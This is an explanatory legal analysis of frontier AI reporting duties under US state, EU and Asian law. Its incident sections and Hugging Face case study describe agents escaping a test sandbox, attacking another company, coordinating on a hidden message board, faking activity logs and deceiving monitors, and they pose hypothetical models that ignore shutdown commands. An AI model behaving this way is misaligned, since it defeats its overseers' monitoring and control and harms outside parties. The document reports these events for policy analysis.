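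According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can use one set of documents for both. Those documents may not meet the EU's requirements, because its Code of Practice also covers harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale. The states' definition of catastrophic risk does not include this.

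Some companies keep the document the law requires separate from their older voluntary one. Anthropic, for instance, published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. The separation matters because a company can be liable for breaking the framework it publishes under the law.

The transparency report is due when the company releases a new frontier model, or earlier. All frontier developers have to give some basic facts:

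- the company's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them

Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A company can include all of this in a system card, the technical document that most leading developers already publish with a new model.

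Both acts also require a transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but neither says how much change is substantial. A large developer's framework has to explain how the company decides. This gives companies a lot of discretion, since they now improve their models every few weeks through further training. A company could set a high threshold and release a series of small updates, none of which needs a report, even if the last version is far more capable than the first.

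Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the full text for five years. Neither act routinely requires them to send that text to the state. If a company redacts the results of a bioweapons test, a Californian official reading the report sees no more than a journalist does, while the AI Office should get the results in the Model Report.

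### Summaries of risks from internal use

Transparency reports come too late for risks that arise before release. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, most of the OpenAI agents ran on an unreleased research model.

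Both states therefore require a large frontier developer to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This is the only routine filing from which either state can learn about the dangers of an unreleased model.

The normal interval is three months, but the two states differ on who can change it. SB 53 lets the developer choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing, and Cal OES could object only that the schedule was unreasonable. In New York, the developer must request a different schedule and get the office's agreement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* advises companies to consider seeking such an agreement so that they can file less often.

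A larger gap is that the duty applies to "any assessment", so a company that has made no new assessment in a quarter may have nothing to summarize. The framework must describe how the company assesses risks from internal use, and a company that promised monthly assessments would have to carry them out. But one that promised an assessment "when appropriate" could go a long time without filing anything of substance. The acts also do not specify how long a summary should be or whether it must name the model.

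Under California's statute, as reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, only staff with a specific need to know can access the summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. New York limits access to authorized staff and also has a public-records exemption, but it cites the wrong section of the act. This is probably a drafting error, and a court would likely read the exemption as covering the summaries.

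The New York office may share summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Narayan proposes that the office share such reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. California's act expressly allows Cal OES to share incident reports and employees' disclosures but does not mention internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could send a worrying summary to the attorney general, the only official who can enforce the act.

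If eight companies file every quarter, each state will receive only 32 summaries a year, but judging one properly takes technical knowledge. In September 2026, New York announced the first full-time hire for its AI oversight office, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office will also need engineers if it is to evaluate the summaries.

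### New York's disclosure statement

California has no equivalent to New York's disclosure statement. The DFS's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened its online registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies that already qualify must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

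The disclosure statement is mostly about the company and doesn't cover the risks of its models. It gives the three official contacts, the names the company does business under, its main address and its New York offices.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires private companies to reveal far more about their owners than public ones. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50% or more. Google would probably have to name little more than its parent companies, while a start-up would have to name its main investors, including some who had already sold their shares.

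The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. Replacing the main contact person might require a new filing.

The act does not say whether the developers' "pro rata shares" of the office's costs depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight companies split it equally, each would pay $500,000. That would be a noticeable expense for a company near the $500 million revenue threshold but trivial for Google.

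Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports the portal's opening under a headline about $1 million fines. The daily penalty for a missing statement is much smaller, but under the act it applies in addition to other penalties. A missing statement might also count as failing to transmit a required document, which would let the attorney general seek the larger sum.

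The DFS office can write rules that add to these requirements. For example, the act suggests requiring companies to report what happened after a critical safety incident and to send their safety frameworks directly to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law does not give Cal OES this broad power. An EconoTimes article published a week after the portal opened mentions no proposed rules. For now, the statute and the portal's form are the best guide to what a company has to submit.

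### China, South Korea and Japan

China requires filings before a launch, mainly to control the content that models produce for the public. Under Article 17 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The article sets no deadline, but in practice providers apply through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and wait for approval before launching the service publicly. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they require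 no equivalent of the American internal-use summaries.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the Western laws. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a training-compute threshold. The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 operations and added further criteria. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local agent to handle the submission. The highest fine under the act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

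Japan requires no filings. Article 7 of its AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires companies to cooperate with national and local government measures, and Article 16 lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. The act has no penalties, so a company that ignored a request would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the ministries. Those risks may matter more in Japan than a small fine does in South Korea.

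### An example with dates

Suppose an American developer had revenue of $600 million in 2026. On 1 March 2027, it learns that a model it is planning will take more than 10^26 operations to train. This will be its first model above either the American or the European threshold. The company has signed the EU's Code and does some of its development in New York. It starts training on 1 April and plans to release the model in the United States and the EU on 1 September.

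| Due date | Filing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notification under Article 52 | European Commission |
| 31 March | Disclosure statement; fees when the department bills them | DFS office |
| 1 April | Safety framework for California and New York | Published |
| 12 April | Completion of the safety framework under the Code | None yet |
| 19 April | Unredacted copy of that framework | AI Office |
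| 1 July, then every three months | Summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | Cal OES and DFS office |
| 31 August | Appointment of an EU representative | The representative, who deals with the AI Office |
| 1 September | Transparency report | Published |
| 1 September | Model Report, or an interim version with the full report by 22 September | AI Office |
| 1 September | Summary of training content | Published |
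| 1 March 2028 | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | AI Office |
| 1 April 2028 | Annual review of the state framework | Published if the company makes material changes |

Only the first date follows directly from what the company learned on 1 March. Even that date could be earlier, because the European threshold is a tenth of the American one. If the engineers already knew in January that the run would pass 10^25 operations, the two weeks began then. The April dates for the EU framework assume that the company takes all the time it is allowed, and they would be earlier if it notified sooner.

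The state duties begin with training, since planning a frontier model does not make a company a frontier developer. Neither act gives a new frontier developer a grace period, so a cautious company would have its framework online on the first day of training. If the company did all its development outside New York, it could probably wait until just before the September release to file its disclosure statement.

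The 1 July date for the first internal-use summary is also a cautious reading. The acts do not specify when the first three months begin, and a model becomes a frontier model only once its training has passed 10^26 operations. A company whose model passed that threshold in August could reasonably argue that it had nothing to summarize in July.

Revenue affects only the state filings. If the company had earned $450 million in 2026, it would still need a basic transparency report for both states, but no framework, internal-use summaries or disclosure statement. The European dates would stay the same. The company would also need to check the rules in Illinois, whose frontier AI law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch.

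## Incident reports and their deadlines

Companies can plan most routine filings months ahead, but incidents happen without warning, and someone at the company has to decide within days, sometimes hours, whether an event meets a legal definition. The definitions matter more than the deadlines, because a deadline applies only to events that meet a definition. Several of the most worrying things AI models did in 2026 probably fell outside the definitions, so companies had no duty to report them.

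### What California counts as a critical safety incident

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) covers four kinds of event. The names in the left-hand column are informal.

| Event | What has to happen | Must someone die or suffer injury? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without authorization | Yes |
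| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No, enough property damage also counts |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

Where the act requires an injury, the injury doesn't have to be serious. A model that escaped its operators' control and broke someone's finger would count. The theft of weights that cost billions of dollars to train would count only if someone died or was hurt as a result.

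The threshold for a catastrophe is much higher. There must be a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human supervision; or evades the control of its developer or user. Damage to intangible property counts, so wiped databases could count toward the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't.

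Suppose a model helped someone make a nerve agent and ten people died. The attorney general could argue that a risk of mass death had materialized and that the ten deaths resulted from it. The company would reply that only harm above the threshold counts. The company's reading is probably more natural, but no court has ruled on it.

The act does not define "loss of control." An agent that keeps running after its operators try to shut it down is easy to classify, but it is harder to say whether a developer has lost control of a model that follows a user's instructions in a way nobody intended.

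Deception is the only one of the four incident types that covers a dangerous event before anyone suffers harm. It doesn't count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Safety teams deliberately try to get models to deceive them, and a duty to report every deception they elicited would discourage them from testing for it. But the exception shouldn't apply if a model disables a monitor during an ordinary coding test and hides what it did, because the testers were trying to measure something else.

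Other conditions exclude more cases. The model has to deceive its developer, so lying to a user or an outside company isn't enough. A model that escapes a test environment through a software flaw, without hiding anything, arguably deceives nobody. The behavior also has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes OpenAI's 27 strange Astra summaries hard to classify.

The act's whistleblower chapter has its own, slightly wider definition, under which weight theft also counts if it damages property, and the model can be of any size. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it doesn't change what the company must report. A security engineer who guards the weights may therefore have whistleblower protection even though the company doesn't have to report most thefts.

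### California's two deadlines

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The act doesn't explain what discovering an incident means. A company could argue that it has discovered only an injury, not an incident, until its investigation shows that loss of control caused the injury. Under that reading, if the investigation took two months, the 15 days would start after it ended.

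The deadline is 24 hours if the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This report goes to an authority suited to the danger, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, and not necessarily to Cal OES. If an AI agent took over the pumps at a chemical plant, the local fire department would be a sensible choice.

The 24-hour rule has an odd gap, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If thieves copied a model's weights and announced that they would use them in an attack the next day, the danger would be imminent, but the theft wouldn't qualify because nobody had been killed or injured yet. SB 53 wouldn't require the company to call the FBI, though almost any company would.

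The report can be very short, and the act doesn't require the company to identify the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat. If the company learns more later, it may file an amended report but doesn't have to. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may also review reports from the public, who can use the same channel.

A large frontier developer that fails to report can face the act's usual civil penalty, which doesn't apply to other developers. The amount depends on how serious the violation is.

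A reportable incident doesn't have to happen in California. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 does not expressly limit its scope to developers based in the state and may apply outside it.

### New York's 72 hours

From January, a developer can miss New York's deadline for reporting an incident while it still has almost two weeks left to report it in California. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists the same four categories of critical safety incidents as California's law in practically the same words, including the exception for evaluations. The laws differ in coverage because New York's requires the model to have some link to the state.

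The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The deadline will usually run from the second point, because a company tends to have grounds for suspicion before it reaches a conclusion.

For example, at 9 a.m. on a Monday, an engineer reads logs that strongly suggest an agent ignored a shutdown command and injured a warehouse worker. The company's lawyers agree on Thursday afternoon that this was a loss of control. If the logs were convincing enough on Monday, the New York report was due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, before the lawyers agreed. In California, the company could say it discovered the incident on Thursday and had 15 days from then to report it.

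The statute doesn't make clear whose knowledge counts. It refers to the developer learning the facts, and a company learns most things through its employees, but a junior engineer may not understand what a log means. New York's DFS office could settle this with a rule. The reasonable-belief test applies only to whether the incident happened. It doesn't widen the definition of a reportable incident, so a company that is certain its weights are gone but has no reason to think anyone was injured still has nothing to report.

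New York nearly adopted California's timing. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul proposed a 15-day deadline, with a report due only when an incident had definitely taken place, but legislative leaders won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test. They did not keep the original, broader definition of a reportable incident. The repealed 2025 text, available from CounselStack, required companies to report each "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. That term included stolen or escaped weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured yet.

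Like California, New York requires companies to report imminent danger to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out, a company that has called the police must still report to the DFS office within 72 hours. California's act also has no provision for an urgent disclosure to replace the ordinary report, so a careful company would file both there too.

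New York requires the same brief information in incident reports as California and also makes amended reports optional, though the DFS office could use its rule-making power to require developers to report causes and remedies. The penalties for failing to report again apply only to large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster notes that they are $1 million and $3 million, down from the original $10 million and $30 million.

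Illinois has a similar rule. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers will have 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred to report it to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The attorney general, who can sue, will therefore see every report, which isn't guaranteed in California or New York. The categories of incident listed in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* look much like California's.

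The Illinois law's starting date is less certain. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the law takes effect at the start of 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start of the duty to publish a safety framework. A cautious company would be ready to report incidents from the start of 2027.

### The European definition

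Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report must include relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

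- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This covers much more than the American definitions. One death is enough, no loss of control is required, and there is no billion-dollar threshold. Discrimination by an AI system could qualify if it broke EU equality law.

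The wording fits models badly, though, because it refers to an AI *system*, such as a chatbot or a medical device, while Article 55 applies to the companies that make the underlying *models*. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* identifies this as a contradiction. The contradiction probably matters little when someone is using the model in a finished product, since the product is a system, but it matters more if thieves copy the weights from a server, because no system has malfunctioned.

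The words "directly or indirectly" are also open to interpretation. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) treated an incident as a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred in the form it did without the incident. Its examples of incidents included misclassifications and "unexpected system behaviour". The draft concerned Article 73, a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. Because Article 73 uses the same definition of a serious incident, the draft reasonably indicates how the Commission might interpret that definition for models.

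A single accident could trigger both reporting duties. If a hospital device runs on a frontier model and harms a patient, the device's provider may have to report the incident under Article 73 once the high-risk rules apply, and the model's provider may have to report it under Article 55. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* warns that companies subject to the high-risk rules may also face civil claims from affected users.

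### The Code's graded deadlines

The Act gives no number of days for models. The safety chapter of the Code, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets deadlines for signatories according to the type of harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights
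- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

A company has twice as long to report a death as a hack, probably because authorities can still contain a spreading intrusion or restore a power grid, while a fatal accident may be over by the time the company hears of it. The Code has no equivalent of the American 24-hour rule for cases where more people are about to die.

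The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The duty to report also applies when the company suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", even without proof. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances but does not define those circumstances. Signatories must also look for incidents in outside sources such as social media posts, research papers and incident databases, rather than wait for a formal complaint.

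The initial report has to cover seven points:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved
- what material exists on the model's part in the incident
- what the company has done or plans to do, if anything
- what it recommends that the authorities do, if anything

The company must record in the report anything it doesn't yet know. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. It must add a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed, and describe any related patterns the company found in its monitoring.

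A serious incident counts as resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company therefore has some control over when the 60 days begin, but it has to keep sending updates until the incident is resolved. It must keep its records for at least five years. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that a company needs to track this information before any harm occurs, or it will lose key evidence. For example, a company that deletes an agent's logs after a week can't reconstruct what the agent did a month ago.

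A provider that breaks Article 55, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would fine it for breaking the Act, since the Code is voluntary. Still, a signatory that missed the five-day deadline would struggle to explain why its delay was not undue. A company that hasn't signed could defend a delay more easily, but would be less certain how long it can safely wait.

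The Code's legal basis is weaker for cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) doesn't list, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in any conflict. A breach that shuts down a hospital clearly qualifies under the Act, but one that exposes some source code may not. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. Legal commentators disagree even about the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be, while Fischer and Presta find the duty to report it unclear.

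### Models that never leave the company

California's and New York's reporting rules both cover incidents with models that a company uses only internally, and their report forms require the company to identify such cases. The main limit is that an accident early in a training run may not count, because the model has not yet passed the computing threshold.

The European text is less clear. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore argue that an incident during a test of an unreleased model isn't reportable. It could add that the Act defines a provider by what it places on the market, so a laboratory that had never released a model would have no duties.

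The European Commission's *Recital 115* supports the opposite reading, because it describes serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Recital 97 adds that the relevant obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk. The Code's definition of "use" includes the signatory's own use, and the Code generally treats all versions of a model together, including advanced versions with few safeguards. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and the Code cannot extend it.

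The argument for reporting seems stronger when the unreleased model is a new version of one already on sale, and it is weakest for an experimental model that the company never plans to sell. Leading developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so the AI Office has good reason to decide soon whether incidents involving unreleased models must be reported.

### Near misses

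*Near misses* are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Aviation regulators collect reports of them because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025.

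Current laws mostly leave out near misses. In the American states, a near miss is reportable only if it meets the deception test. In the EU, a serious incident has to lead to harm, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* concludes that legislators chose to define it by its outcome, although most of the Act is about possible outcomes. The Code mentions near misses only as background to a serious incident. If a model nearly disrupted a power grid ten times and succeeded on the eleventh, the company would report the eleventh attempt and include the earlier ten as a pattern in its final report.

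The AI Office might still learn of a near miss through a Model Report, which a signatory has to update if an event seriously weakens its case for the model's safety. This route is slower, and the signatory judges whether the event was serious enough to require an update.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Because agents constantly do unexpected things, a small state office could receive thousands of reports about failed commands and misread instructions. Companies might also monitor their models less closely if everything they found created a legal duty. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbors, which would give companies some protection for candid early reports, could help with the monitoring problem. Limiting the number of reports requires a definition that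 covers only the few events worth reading about, and the deception test shows how hard such a definition is to write.

### Federal requests and China's deadlines

Anthropic revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. But Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report such incidents.

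The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. If Michael's process became formal guidance and was strict enough, California and New York could accept it in place of their own rules. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each federal report when they filed it.

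China's deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules and are much shorter. Under the Cyberspace Administration's national reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident. Central government bodies have two hours and most other network operators have four. An incident counts as relatively serious if it leaks personal data on more than a million people or causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The final report is due within 30 days after the operator finishes dealing with the incident.

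### The rules side by side

| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that one occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Under the Code, when it is aware of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects it |
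| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DFS office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Contents | Date, reasons, short description, internal use or not | The same | Seven points at first under the Code; cause and related patterns by the final report |
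| Follow-up | Optional amendment | Optional amendment, unless the office makes further rules | Under the Code, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three invented events below all happen in 2027 to the same company. It is a large frontier developer, sells its models in New York and the EU, and has signed the Code.

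### Stolen weights and no injuries

On Wednesday 3 March, the security team finds that hackers have copied the weights of the company's best-selling model. Nobody has suffered any injury.

The company owes no incident report to California or New York. Weight theft is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The theft also doesn't count as a catastrophe, even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because people stole them without the model's involvement. The company may still tell Cal OES about the theft, and data breach or securities laws may require it to notify someone else.

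That could change months later if the thieves used the model to sabotage a factory and a worker died. The theft would then have resulted in a death, and both states' reporting periods could start. But the company would have to find out that the attackers had used its model, which is difficult when the stolen copy runs on someone else's computers.

In Europe, the company should send the AI Office an initial report by Monday 8 March, under the five-day rule. The Code's definition of copying weights includes copying by an "unauthorised actor", so theft by people counts. If the investigation continues, the next report is due by 5 April. If the company resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June.

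It is unclear whether the Act itself requires any of this. It would only if the theft counted as serious harm to property, or if the Commission's non-binding guidelines are right to treat cybersecurity breaches as reportable. A company that signed the Code has promised to follow its timetable and would be unwise to dispute the requirement, but a company that hasn't signed might dispute it.

### A death linked to a model

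On Monday 5 April, the company learns that a man in Belgium has died after taking a dangerous combination of medicines. His chat history shows that the company's chatbot told him the combination was safe.

The American state laws probably don't require a report. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice isn't out of control in the ordinary sense. A broader reading could include any model that acts against its safety training, but then almost every harmful answer would count as a loss of control.

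The EU rules do apply. A death is a serious incident even if the model caused it only indirectly, so the company has until Thursday 15 April to report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, the Belgian authorities. It only has to suspect with reasonable likelihood that the advice and the death are linked, even if it can't establish that the man would have lived without the advice. The chat history seems to be enough to support that suspicion. The link would be much weaker if he had already decided to take the medicines before opening the chatbot. Suicides after long conversations with a chatbot are likely to be the hardest cases, because a person's reasons are rarely clear and the model may have been one influence among several.

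If the man had died in Ohio, the company's duty to report the death in Europe would be uncertain. The definition of a serious incident doesn't require the harm to happen in the EU, but the Act regulates the EU market, and the company could argue that a death elsewhere is outside its scope.

The answer in the United States would change if the company's agent had been controlling a drug pump and had continued after staff told it to stop. That looks like a loss of control that caused a death. If the company had the facts at noon on 5 April, it would have to report to New York by noon on 8 April and to California by 20 April. If the same agent were still running pumps for other patients, the company would also have to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

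### A model that escapes a test

On Wednesday 5 May, an unreleased model is taking a hacking test in a sealed environment. It finds a flaw in the software, reaches the internet and logs in to another company's server. It reads a few files and changes nothing, and engineers shut it down an hour later.

In California and New York, whether the company must report the escape depends on whether the model deceived it. The escape caused no injury, so it can't count under loss of control. The company probably has nothing to report if the model only used the flaw. But if the model also sent false data to a monitor so that engineers wouldn't notice, it deceived its developer to subvert monitoring. The exception for evaluations shouldn't apply, because the company designed this test to elicit hacking, not deception.

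The company would still have to decide whether the behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Its lawyers could point out that the model did very little after it got out. A safety researcher could answer that a model willing to blind its monitors is dangerous whatever it does next. If the event qualifies, New York's deadline is Saturday 8 May and California's is Thursday 20 May.

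Past cases give developers grounds not to report a breakout. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition, and according to GovAI, Californian officials thought that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below it.

In the EU, an escape that never touched anyone else's computers would be a near miss, and no report would be due. This case is harder to classify because of the login to the server. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's deadline is Monday 10 May. The company could argue that reading a few files wasn't serious, that the Act doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, or that it was testing an unreleased model, and any of these arguments might succeed. In Washington, the task force would expect to be told immediately, though it has cited no statute that would penalize a delay.

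The owner of the affected server may have the most urgent need to know about an incident, but none of these rules requires the developer to tell the owner. Fischer and Presta report that when one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. An outside laboratory may also be running the test, as when Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Under the state laws, the developer must report the incident, not the laboratory, so the laboratory's contract should require it to call the developer the same day.

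## How the reporting rules applied to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a hacking test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials thought the break-in fell below their state's reporting threshold. OpenAI reported it to the EU, although lawyers still disagree about whether the company had to.

### The break-in and the first accounts of it

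OpenAI switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could accurately measure how well they hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. They found a flaw in OpenAI's systems, got out and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they targeted the company as a possible source of the test answers. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched that month, and a more capable one that it had not released.

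| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | First recorded action of the attack |
| 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 31 July | A European Commission official says OpenAI had already informed the Commission |
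| 10 August | A Californian official tells a legislative hearing that the hack did not meet the state's threshold |
| 26 August | Outside investigators publish their findings |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it announced the attack, it blamed an autonomous AI agent and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. DW reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. After OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, Delangue said he strongly believed the company had meant no harm.

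Early reports described more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. Hugging Face later reported about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, with the agents inside its systems for about two and a half of those days. An EU incident report has to give the start and end of an incident, so a company that had reported the earlier timeline would have had to correct it.

The best evidence of the attack's scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August, after working on the case with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to a summary of the findings by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity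 logs. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore cannot establish when OpenAI knew enough for a reporting deadline to start.

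### Whether California required a report

KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. It reasoned that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The conclusion is defensible, but both reasons are incomplete.

Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident clearly don't apply, because the break-in injured nobody and no account suggests damage close to $1 billion. The fourth type, which KQED's summary omits, covers a model deceiving its developer and doesn't require an injury. The law excludes deception during a test only if the developer designed the test to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking.

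The faked logs are therefore the most important finding under California's reporting rules. If the agents altered the logs to hide their actions from OpenAI, their behavior probably met the first part of the deception test. It is harder to tell whether it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A lawyer arguing for disclosure could point out that the agents attacked a real company without human direction and escaped their developer's control, both of which the act lists among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents also cooperated, which makes it harder to dismiss the episode as one model's odd behavior. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that nobody had shown how an attack on a platform for AI tools would kill 50 people, and that Hugging Face had stopped it within days. I don't think either argument is frivolous, and no court has ruled on the phrase.

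Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, agreed with OpenAI. He told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings 16 days later, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident did not meet the deception test. The office's view is not final, because the attorney general, who enforces the act, has announced an investigation.

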